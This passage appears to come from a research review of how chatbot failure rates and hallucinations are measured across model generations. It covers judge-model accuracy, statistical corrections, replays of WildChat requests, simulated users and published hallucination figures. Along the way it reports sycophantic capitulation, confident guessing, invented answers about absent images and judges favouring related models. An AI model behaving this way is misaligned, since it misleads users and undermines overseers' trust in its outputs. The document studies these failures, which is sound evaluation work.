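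Judges also disagree about which model gives the better answers. The table shows the share of answers that each of four judges rated as good when Hong and colleagues gave two models the same difficult requests.

| Judge | GPT-5.2's answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5% | 95.9% |
| Trained reward model | 30.8% | 57.1% |

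GPT-5.2 leads by 37 points when it is the judge but trails by 26 when the reward model is. The two Gemini judges put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead, but they pass nearly everything, so differences between models are hard to see. Not all judges favour their own model family, however. Claude Opus 4.7 consistently under-rated Claude models in head-to-head comparisons.

In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how well models choose the better of two answers, using URM-Bench, a set of 800 pairs of answers from real logs. Some pairs come from users who saw two answers and picked one. In others, the user had asked the chatbot to try again, and the researchers assumed that the second answer was better. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Eighteen general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, had accuracies between 0.55 and 0.65, while ten human annotators averaged 0.83.

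The gap between the prompted judges and the annotators was widest on pairs where the better answer was better because it suited the user's preferred style. The judges averaged 0.54 on these pairs, and the annotators 0.81. This gap matters for measuring behavioural failures such as overlong answers. Hong and colleagues again did better with a trained model, which reached 0.77 on the whole set, or 0.82 with a short profile of the user. They had trained it on requests to try again, one of the two signals used to build the test, so it may do less well on other evidence of what users want.

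### Correcting the failure rate

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can work back from its count to the true rate. Let *r* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches and *c* the share of good answers that it passes. The judge's count consists of the failures it catches and the good answers it wrongly rejects:

observed rate = *r s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

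Collecting the terms in *r* gives

observed rate = (1 − *c*) + *r*(*s* + *c* − 1),

and therefore

*r* = (observed rate − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models in the same way.

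Suppose a judge has Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on UXBench, with *s* = 0.615 and *c* = 0.891. If an older model fails on 20% of requests, the judge reports a failure rate of 0.20 × 0.615 + 0.80 × 0.109, or 21.0%. If a newer model fails on 10%, the judge reports 16.0%. The reported rate falls by only about a quarter, although the true rate halves. Even a model that never failed would appear to fail on 10.9% of requests, because the judge wrongly rejects that share of good answers.

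This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true failure rate is about 22%. The judge overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones, so even if its figure for an older model is accurate, its figure for a newer one may not be.

Youden's *J*, defined as *s* + *c* − 1, is the fraction of any change in the true failure rate that appears in the judge's results. Here it is 0.506, or about half. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by the average of *s* and *c*, which ranks them in the same order as *J*. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when failures are uncommon. If a model fails on 20% of requests, a judge that passed every answer would be 80% accurate, but its *J* would be zero and it would never detect an improvement.

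### When the failures change

The correction works only if *s* and *c* are right for the model under test. Lee and colleagues show that it still holds when the proportion of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge remains equally good at recognising each. A new generation of models may also change how well the judge recognises bad answers, because its failures can be harder to spot.

Suppose the newer model still fails on 20% of requests, but its failures are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them. The judge then labels 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.109, or 16.7%, of requests as failures. This is close to the 16.0% it would label as failures if the true rate had halved. The last column of the table shows the result of correcting each count with the *s* measured on the older model.

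| | True rate | Share of failures caught | Judge reports | After correction with *s* = 0.615 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 0.615 | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| Newer model, half as many failures | 10% | 0.615 | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Newer model, equally many but subtler | 20% | 0.40 | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Newer model, factual errors gone | 10% | 0.43 | 14.1% | 6.3% |

In the third row, the failure rate has not improved, but the correction makes it appear to fall from 20% to 11.5%. In the last row, the mix of failures changes, but no individual failure becomes subtler. Half of the older model's failures are factual errors and half are behavioural. The judge catches 80% of the factual errors and 43% of the behavioural failures, an average of 61.5%. The newer model makes no factual errors but has as many behavioural failures as before. The judge catches only 43% of these, so the corrected rate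 comes out at 6.3% when it should be 10%.

The 80% and 43% are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Hong and colleagues suspect that judges are less familiar with verbosity, weak engagement and emotional insensitivity than with factual errors, and so over-rate answers. If so, a judge will tend to exaggerate progress when factual errors fall faster than these behavioural failures.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used test questions with known answers to measure how much a judge's accuracy can vary depending on which model it grades. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, its *J* was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, so one correction could reasonably serve both. In biology, the values were 0.18 and 0.53, and using the same correction for both models could produce a confident estimate that the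 better model was the worse one.

The mismatch can also depend on who made the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. The paper recommends checking each judge's error rates on each model against known answers. A comparison of generations would then need a separate set of human-labelled answers for each generation.

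Those sets need to be fairly large. Suppose people label 400 random answers from the newer model, which fails on 10% of requests, and the researchers use those labels to estimate *s* and *c*. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' formula, even if the judge has labelled an unlimited number of other answers. Counting the failures in the 400 answers, without using the judge, would give a margin of about 3 points.

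It is better to start from the human count and use the judge only to adjust it. This method, PPI++, compares how often the judge finds failures in all the answers with how often it finds them in the human-labelled ones, and shifts the human estimate by part of the difference. Fiedler found it much steadier than a shared correction in simulations where the judge's accuracy varied between models. But with a judge as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 on UXBench, it would narrow the margin for the 400 answers only from about 2.9 points to 2.7.

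For now, most of the precision has to come from human labels. With 400 human-labelled answers from each generation, the margin of error on the difference in failure rates is about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10% but not one from 20% to 17%.

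## Giving a newer model the same requests

In a replay, a newer model answers requests that people once sent to an older one, and the same judge labels both sets of answers. For the first version of their study, published in March 2026, Potts and Sudhof had only the old conversations, so they asked a judge model to predict which failures a better model would repeat. They ran a replay for the later version, and it contradicted most of that prediction.

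### The forecast that 94% of failures would persist

The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read 1,044 failed WildChat conversations, including at least 100 from each archetype, and gave usable answers for 1,038. For each conversation, it decided whether the older model lacked the knowledge, reasoning or skill for the task and, separately, whether the failure came from how the model behaved. It then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely the same dynamics were to persist in a substantially more capable model.

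The judge classified 58% of the failures as primarily interactional, 7% as primarily a lack of capability, and 33% as substantially both. In 79% of the failures, the model answered when it could have asked for missing information or pointed out that the request was unclear. The judge expected 94% of the failures to persist, 90% "probably" and only 4% "definitely".

In one conversation, a teacher asked for directions, in 75 words, for running the first meeting of a professional learning community at a school. The model wrote generic directions, went over the limit and didn't ask about the grade or subject. The judge found no gap in the model's knowledge and expected a better model to behave the same way. In another, a user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. The model described Sweden's 480 days of leave but, according to the judge, left out a minimum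 period of employment. A better model might know the rule, but the judge expected it to give legal advice just as confidently.

The teacher's case shows a weakness in this reasoning. A better model could keep to 75 words and write directions that suit any grade. The teacher might then be satisfied, and the response would no longer count as a failure even if the model still hadn't asked a question.

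The ratings also varied surprisingly little between groups. The judge expected 89% to 97% of failures to persist in every group, including visible failures, a fifth of which it had attributed mainly to capability. It attributed 40% of all failures at least partly to capability but expected all but about 6% of all failures to persist, so it must have expected at least 85% of that 40% to persist. A more capable model would by definition remove some or all of the capability problem, so the judge was assuming that behaviour alone would nearly always make these conversations fail.

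Potts and Sudhof acknowledged that they were relying on one model's answer to a hypothetical question, and suggested testing the prediction on newer models.

### The replay

For their Future-2K test, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 requests from WildChat conversations with a single user message and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The original ChatGPT answers had failed on 41.7% of the requests, and the newer models failed on under 10%.

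ChatGPT's original answers failed on about 834 requests. Claude Opus 4.6 had forecast that 94% of those failures would persist, which means a newer model would still fail on about 784 of the requests. Each of the four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, failed on fewer than 200. Even if ChatGPT had also failed on all of those, no more than 24% of the original failures persisted, so the forecast was wrong.

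The replay didn't test exactly what the judge had predicted. The forecast covered long conversations as well as short ones, and it used the first version's narrower definition of failure. The later definition includes milder failures, which may be easier to avoid, and long conversations may have problems that a better first answer doesn't solve. These differences could explain part of the gap between 94% and 24%, but would have to be very large to explain most of it.

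The remaining failures were divided among the archetypes in much the same proportions as before, so most kinds of failure must have become rarer together. If one archetype made up 30% of both the original 834 failures and 180 later ones, its count would have fallen from 250 to 54, or by 78%, about the same as the total.

The stable mix is weaker evidence about behaviours that can't develop in one exchange, such as a death spiral. The archetypes also don't cleanly separate factual errors from behavioural failures, and the paper gives no before-and-after count for its factual-error signal. Future-2K therefore shows that behavioural failures can fall a long way between generations, but it doesn't show whether factual errors fell faster.

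### Behaviours that remained

The individual signals changed much less evenly than the archetypes did. The table compares the original answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the 2,000 requests.

| Signal | What the model does | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic drift | Moves away from what the user asked | 74 | 0 | −100% |
| Generating without clarifying | Answers an unclear request without asking | 790 | 434 | −45% |
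| Silent assumption | Fills in a missing detail without telling the user | 316 | 199 | −37% |
| Over-delivery | Gives more than the user asked for | 344 | 558 | +62% |

The judge had found generating without clarifying in most of the old failures. This behaviour was more persistent than drift, but it still fell by nearly half. Sonnet 4.6 still guessed often, but most of its guesses were good enough. It failed on fewer than 200 requests, so at least 234 of the 434 answers that showed this behaviour were successes.

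The same calculation shows that at least 358 of the 558 answers with over-delivery counted as successes. Users might still find some of those 358 tiresome. In UXBench, users of the Chinese assistant complained about verbosity or repetition more than anything else, and judges were often too generous to answers that users disliked.

It is also unclear how much over-delivery rose. Potts and Sudhof found very poor agreement between judges on the signals that persisted or grew, with kappas of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose two judges each apply a label to 28% of answers, about the rate of over-delivery for Sonnet 4.6. With a kappa of 0.10, the second judge would label only about 35% of the answers that the first had labelled, compared with 28% if it chose at random. With a kappa of 0.21, it would label about 43%.

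Judges who disagree about individual answers can still detect a real trend, because each may apply its own consistent standard for what counts as too much. Researchers could check whether each judge's labels show a rise when counted separately, and whether the rise remains among answers of similar length, since a longer answer contains more material that a judge might consider unnecessary.

Poor labelling can't account for every increase. The number of answers labelled as malfunctions rose from 30 to 69, and the judges agreed well on this label (kappa = 0.78). In the first version of the study, the label meant that the output had broken down into garbled text. Even after the rise, malfunctions affected only about 3.5% of the answers.

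Future-2K leaves open Potts and Sudhof's original claim that greater capability *alone* wouldn't cure behaviours such as guessing and drifting. Between releases, developers also train a model on examples and ratings of good answers, which can teach it to stay on topic or ask more questions. Because Future-2K compares finished models, it can't separate the effects of this training from those of capability. Users benefit either way, but the cause affects whether the next gain in capability is likely to reduce these failures again.

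### Testing paired results

In a replay, each request produces a pair of results, one for each model. Researchers can learn more from the pairs than from the two failure rates alone.

Suppose people label an older and a newer model's answers to the same 400 requests and find that the older model fails on 80 (20%) and the newer one on 60 (15%).

| | Newer model succeeds | Newer model fails | Total |
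|---|---|---|---|
| Older model succeeds | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| Older model fails | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

On 340 requests, the models either both succeed or both fail, so those requests don't favour either model. Of the other 60, the newer model alone succeeds on 40 and the older model alone succeeds on 20. If the two models were equally reliable, we would expect each to succeed on about 30 of those 60.

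McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. If *b* is the number of requests on which only the older model fails, and *c* the number on which only the newer model fails, the statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

McNemar's statistic in this example is (40 − 20)² / 60, or 6.67. Two equally reliable models would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one as high as 6.67 about 1% of the time. When there are few disagreements, it is safer to calculate the exact probability that coin tosses would split at least this unevenly, which is 1.3% here. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong and colleagues used the exact test to check whether judge models chose the better of two answers more often when they had a profile of the user.

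If researchers ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples of 400, the probability would be about 6%, which many would consider too high to count as evidence of a difference. Pairing also reduces the margin of error on the difference between the failure rates from about 5.3 percentage points to 3.8.

The benefit of giving both models the same requests depends on how often one model fails where the other succeeds. A fall in the failure rate from 20% to 17% means 12 fewer failures in 400 requests. If the newer model fixes 36 failures and introduces 24, McNemar's statistic is 2.4. If it fixes 16 and introduces 4, the net gain is the same but the statistic is 7.2. A small improvement is therefore easier to detect when the two models otherwise succeed and fail on the same requests.

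Some disagreements occur even when the model hasn't changed, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the older model in the example answers all 400 requests again, and this time succeeds on 25 of the 80 it failed before and fails on 25 of the 320 it handled. Its failure rate is still 20%. But if researchers had replayed only the 80 failed requests, the model would seem to have fixed 31% of its failures.

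This is a problem for any test that uses only requests with bad original answers. The newer model in the example repairs half of the older model's 80 failures, but the older model would repair 31% of them on a second attempt, so the baseline should be 31% rather than zero. Such a test also misses the 20 new failures. Hong and colleagues drew the requests for *UXBench Pro* from 71,221 sessions with explicit negative feedback, so both problems apply to its repair rates. Future-2K also includes requests that ChatGPT handled well, so it can show new failures as well as repairs.

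Chance does not plausibly explain the improvement in Future-2K. Even in the least favourable case, where all of a newer model's failures (at most 200) were on requests that ChatGPT had handled, McNemar's test statistic would be (834 − 200)² / 1,034, or about 389. But the test assumes that every label is correct, so it would not detect a judge's bias toward the newer model.

### How far the replay can be trusted

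Three of the four models that Potts and Sudhof tested also helped label the signals, so they were judging their own answers or those of closely related models. They may have missed mistakes they would make themselves. But if the true failure rate had stayed at 41.7%, the judges would have had to miss more than three quarters of the newer models' failures while finding nearly all of ChatGPT's.

A smaller bias is more plausible. Suppose the judges caught 80% of ChatGPT's failures but only 40% of the newer models' failures, and never rejected a good answer. The true failure rate would then have fallen from about 52% to at most 25%, which is still a large improvement, though smaller than the published one.

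Replaying only single messages may also underrate models that ask questions. A question may be exactly what a user with a vague request needs, but nobody answers it in the replay. The judge sees that the user received no letter, recipe or plan, and may count the exchange as a failure, while a model that guesses gives the judge something to approve. Without the user's reply, the test can't show whether the question would have led to a better answer.

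The requests date from 2023 and 2024, and users have since changed what they ask. Some of the right answers have changed too. The best phone to buy in 2023 is probably not the best one now, so the judge has to decide which year the answer should fit. WildChat has also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained the newer models on some of its conversations. The researchers reached the newer models through a programming interface, which can behave differently from the product most people use.

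These problems make the exact failure rates uncertain, but they don't all make the newer models look better. For example, a judge may be lenient towards a familiar style and too harsh on a clarifying question. The result is good evidence that newer models give better first answers to these requests, but it provides much less information about what happens when a conversation continues.

### Simulated users

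The later messages in a log are hard to replay because they respond to the older model's answers. Suppose a user received a long answer in 2023 and wrote "make it shorter". If the newer model's answer is already short, the same message no longer makes sense. *PersonaForge* (2026) points out that a replay keeps people's real words but can't adapt them to the new answers.

Researchers can instead have another language model play the user. They give this simulator a goal, some facts and sometimes a personality, and it writes each message in response to the chatbot's last reply. The chatbot receives only the conversation.

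*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in this way on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. Each simulated user had a private card describing their needs and habits. One card, for example, might describe an impatient patient who dislikes sharing personal information. For comparison, a neutral user without a card brought the same task. In every area except mathematics, the different users started from the same opening question and first reply, then continued in their own way. Judges scored whether the chatbot completed the task and, separately, whether it met the needs the user had expressed.

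These conversations revealed problems that a single answer can't show. In one finance conversation, a client challenged GPT-6 Astra's recommendation without offering any new facts. The model withdrew the recommendation and its task score fell from 64.8 to 53.4, although the judge gave it full credit for meeting the client's needs. Across the models tested on that question, 17 answers initially agreed with the experts' preferred one, but 16 of them no longer did after the challenge. In coding, 43.8% of the conversations that produced a working program left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet.

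Scores also depended heavily on the choice of simulated user. On the same 132 customer service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with self-doubting users but only 72.0% with users who asked for reasons. An average over both groups therefore depends on how many of each the researchers include, and Deng and colleagues don't know how common these types are among real users. In health, models' coverage of the questions a doctor should ask averaged about 7 points higher with an informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, time-conscious novice.

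### When the simulator changes the result

Even with the same tasks and personalities, changing the simulator, the model that plays the user, can change the failure rate. *FIGS* (2026) tested three chatbots with simulators of different strengths. It measured sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and another kind of failure, abbreviated CV. Sycophancy rates hardly changed, but CV failures rose sharply when Astra played the user instead of a DeepSeek model.

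| Chatbot | CV failures, DeepSeek as user | CV failures, Astra as user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 10% | 31% | 21 points |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 42% | 25 points |
| Gemini | 40% | 63% | 23 points |

The researchers examined 28 scenarios that the DeepSeek chatbot passed with one simulator and failed with the other. They found that the stronger simulator escalated the conversation, while the weaker one asked cleaner questions that were easier to handle. If a study used the weaker simulator for an older chatbot and the stronger one for its successor, it could report a large rise in failures even if both chatbots behaved the same.

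However, the three chatbots ranked in the same order with both simulators, and the gaps between them changed by only a few points. Comparing two generations can therefore be informative even if neither failure rate is realistic, as long as the same simulator plays the user for both.

A simulator is safer to use if it comes from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots help people manage emotions, used Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulators, and each gave its own model a higher score. With those models removed, the two simulators ranked the rest in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93). In PersonaChatBench, GPT-6 Luna played most of the users and did most of the grading, and GPT models took the first four places for meeting users' needs. They may deserve those places, but a preference for related models could have helped them.

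Small changes to a simulator's instructions may matter less. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) kept Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated user and gave it more adversarial guidance. The share of conversations in which the test detected a failure rose from 35.9% to 39.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12.0 points, which is too wide to rule out a rise of 10 points. Editing the simulated user's typing style lowered the rate by 1.2 points, and the interval for that change, from −4.2 to 1.4 points, suggests that any effect is small.

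### Comparing simulated users with real ones

Deng and colleagues had an automatic auditor check whether the simulated users stayed within their assigned facts and personalities. In the five areas with a pass or fail verdict, an average of 95.7% of conversations passed. The researchers acknowledge that the audit doesn't show that simulated users behave like people.

A better check is to compare the simulator with real conversations. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong and colleagues cut off 150 real sessions partway through, had a simulator continue them, and compared the results with what the users had actually done. Showing the simulator examples of real users' messages made its wording more realistic for 11 of 12 underlying models. The simulator's feedback behaviour, such as when it signalled dissatisfaction, improved on each measure for only 3 of the 10 models with complete results.

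Some simulators also behaved in ways that could distort a count of failures. GPT-5.2 repeated itself much more often than real users did. Since researchers use repeated requests as a sign that a chatbot has failed, it could make a good chatbot look bad. Another simulator, Hunyuan-3, had the most realistic style, but in 82% of the sessions with at least two ratings, all four of its scores for the conversation stayed the same after the first turn. Its ratings would therefore show little difference between a conversation that improved and one that got worse.

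A simulator's rule for leaving a conversation can have a similar effect. Hong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 ended two thirds of its first answers with an offer to continue. The model had both the most simulated users who left satisfied and the most who gave up. They warn that this pattern may partly reflect the simulator's stopping rule. Real users might ignore the offer.

Training on real conversations can make simulators more realistic. Chang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on conversations from their study and tested it on new questions, comparing ten simulated conversations per question with those of real participants. The trained simulator was better than an untrained one at predicting how often people would reach the right answer, and its opening messages were worded more like theirs. A simulator trained this way can reproduce some of the ways people leave out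 information, but it may need new training data as users' habits change.

### Two pairs of successive models

PersonaChatBench includes successive models that share a name, so it also allows a small comparison between generations. Higher scores are better in every row below.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health tasks | 56.7 | 41.0 | 47.1 | 45.7 |
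| Coding tasks | 92.3 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 88.6 |
| Mathematics tasks | 95.2 | 95.4 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Finance tasks | 50.6 | 36.0 | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| Customer service tasks | 89.0 | 82.2 | 92.6 | 94.2 |
| Meeting users' needs, average | 88.1 | 89.1 | 79.4 | 80.9 |

The newer Gemini model did slightly better almost everywhere. GPT-6 Sol improved a little in coding and mathematics, where results usually have a clear test, but did much worse in health and finance. GPT-6 Sol isn't OpenAI's flagship, and it may differ in size or cost from the older Sol model despite the shared name. Deng and colleagues also warn that the configurations of the simulators and judges varied between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

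The large fall in health may be partly because the simulated patients disclosed less to the newer model. They shared about 62% of the relevant facts with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 37% with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol still scored 98.5 for meeting patients' needs, almost the same as its predecessor, but the judge could score those needs in only 291 of its conversations, compared with 834 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

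## Measuring whether factual errors have fallen

Potts and Sudhof's replay found that most kinds of failure fell together, but it did not separately count false statements before and after. Evidence on false statements comes from the figures developers publish with each new model and from outside audits. Developers usually report a "hallucination rate", where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. There are several ways to calculate this rate, and the results can move in opposite directions.

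### Counting claims and counting answers

A claim-level rate divides the false claims in a model's answers by all the factual claims in them. An answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one error, or at least one serious error. A longer answer gives the model more chances to be wrong, so the answer-level rate depends on length as well as accuracy. If an answer contains *n* claims and each has an independent probability *p* of being false, then

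share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an answer makes 10 claims and 5% of claims are false, 40% of answers contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. If a newer model makes 23% fewer false claims, so that 3.85% are false, and still makes 10 claims per answer, the share drops to 32%. If it makes 13 claims per answer, the share returns to 40%. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people will get several facts about them wrong. The true shares would therefore be lower, but length would have the same effect.

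OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. The improvement therefore helped users who wanted a single fact, such as a date, but did little for those who relied on the whole answer. Taken literally, the 23% figure means that at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were false, though OpenAI may have meant that false claims fell by 23%.

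### Knowing more and guessing more

Neither rate shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. For that, researchers can use questions with a single correct answer and calculate

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

The denominator is every question the model failed to answer correctly. In this invented example, two models face the same 100 questions.

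| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 45 | 20 | 35 | 31% | 36% |
| Newer model | 65 | 28 | 7 | 30% | 80% |

The newer model answers more questions correctly, and a slightly larger share of the answers it attempts are correct. But its users receive 28 wrong answers, up from 20, because it now guesses on most of the questions it can't answer.

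Whether users are better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The newer model gives 20 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones than the older model. If a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, both compared with "I don't know", the older model is better. That could easily be the case for a question about a drug dose, but is unlikely for a trivia question.

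OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the shares of correct and wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web search. The last two columns below are calculated from those shares.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini, its successor | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
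| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, its successor | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| GPT-5 main, its successor | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |

o4-mini would beat its successor by two points on a leaderboard that counted only correct answers, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The two larger GPT-5 models reduced wrong answers much less, and GPT-5 Thinking still guessed at 40 of every 45 questions it didn't get right.

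Guessing was already a concern with earlier models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that early models often avoided questions, whereas larger models with more training from human feedback more often gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers often missed the errors.

Since then, developers have trained models specifically not to guess. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for saying that it couldn't do them. OpenAI reports that on AbstentionBench, a test with unanswerable and underspecified questions, o3 declined 44% of the questions it should have declined and GPT-5 Thinking declined 53%, which means the newer model still answered nearly half of them.

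Later releases did not all continue in the same direction. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, and the model followed the format instead of reporting that it had no image. According to a newsletter by karozieminski, Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, judged GPT-5.5 more likely to answer a question when it lacks the knowledge to do so. GPT-5.5 may therefore resemble the newer model in the hypothetical example.

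### OpenAI's comparisons of successive models

OpenAI has the longest series of published comparisons for ordinary requests. The table shows the change from the older model to the newer one. The GPT-5.4 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The figures for the faster Instant models come from VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8% as OpenAI shifts focus* and The Verge (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figures come from Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026).

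| Newer and older model | Prompts | Judge | False claims | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, o3 | Typical ChatGPT prompts, search on | Model with web access | −65% | −78% (major errors) |
| GPT-5 main, GPT-4o | Typical ChatGPT prompts, search on | Model with web access | −26% | −44% (major errors) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, its predecessors | Typical ChatGPT prompts | Model with web access | Level or slightly better | Level or slightly better |
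| GPT-5.3 Instant, earlier models | Medicine, law and finance | OpenAI, internally | −26.8% with search, −19.7% without | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, earlier models | Based on user feedback, search on | OpenAI, internally | −22.5% | |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | Flagged by users | OpenAI, internally | −33% | −18% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | Flagged by users | OpenAI, internally | "23% more likely" correct | −3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | OpenAI, internally | −52.5% | |
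| GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | Hard conversations flagged by users | OpenAI, internally | −37.3% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Launch-day figures | OpenAI, internally | −66%, later −79% (hallucination rate) | |

GPT-5's comparison with its predecessors is the most informative, because OpenAI also published the number of correct claims per answer, so readers can check whether the model made fewer errors by saying less. By a rough calculation from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the chart behind the first two rows, o3's average answer contained 7.7 correct claims and 1.1 false ones, and GPT-5 Thinking's contained 7.2 and 0.3. Users therefore got 0.5 fewer correct claims per answer and 0.8 fewer false ones. The result was less favourable for the faster model, GPT-5 main, which averaged 5.9 correct claims and 0.6 false ones, compared with 6.8 and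 1.0 for GPT-4o. Its answers lost about two correct claims for every false one removed.

The judge in this test was a model that could search the web. People who checked a set of the claims it had extracted agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with a false-claim rate of 4.5%, so the exact rates are doubtful. The finding that GPT-5 Thinking had a lower false-claim rate than o3 is more secure, because the same judge marked both models and the gap was very wide.

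The prompts matter as much as the judge. On three sets of public test prompts, which mostly ask for details about a person, object or concept, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* puts GPT-5 Thinking at 0.7% to 1.0% false claims and o3 at 4.5% to 5.7%. On typical ChatGPT prompts the rates were 4.5% and 12.7%. So o3's rate on the test prompts was about the same as GPT-5 Thinking's on real ones, and anyone who compared those two numbers would have seen no progress at all. (o3 itself was the judge for the public prompts, and it still found several times more errors in its own answers than in its successor's.)

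For the same reason, rates from different system cards can't be joined into one long trend. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives figures read from the charts in the December 2025 GPT-5.2 card. In these figures, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false, down from 4.5% in the August card, but 7.3% of its answers had a major error, up from 4.8%, even though the model was nominally the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in its discussion of safety tests, that scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable, because graders, datasets and policies change.

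The GPT-5.2 charts also suggest that progress isn't steady. Aigazine reads them as showing that GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures, with 1.5% false claims and 8.8% of answers containing a major error, compared with 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. But stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, relays figures from Mashable that seem to describe answers without web search, in which the rate falls with each model, from 16.8% to 12.7% to 10.9%. Both accounts are second-hand. Aigazine's headline figure of 40% also describes a small absolute change, since a fall from 1.5% to 0.8% means 7 fewer false claims in 1,000. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 only as level with its predecessors or slightly better.

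As with replays of failed requests, part of the improvement on flagged conversations could be chance, unless OpenAI also generated fresh answers from the older model. Flags also miss errors that users don't notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that the remaining errors are convincing ones, and that people may stop checking once a chatbot is right often enough. If so, a test built from flagged errors would miss a growing share of the errors that matter, though Axios does not measure this.

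The GPT-5.5 card reports a less favourable result on ordinary conversations. OpenAI sampled representative ChatGPT prompts, generated new answers and had them labelled for several kinds of deception. GPT-5.5 had a higher rate of "fabricated facts" than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations produced false alarms, which may have affected the two models differently. It had not established whether this was the case when it published the card.

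Developers can also revise the rates they publish. Fortune found that on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's announcement first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% and later as 2%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Astra's rate is much lower than Sol's in both versions, but the reported improvement grew from about two thirds to nearly four fifths within hours, and outsiders cannot check which is right.

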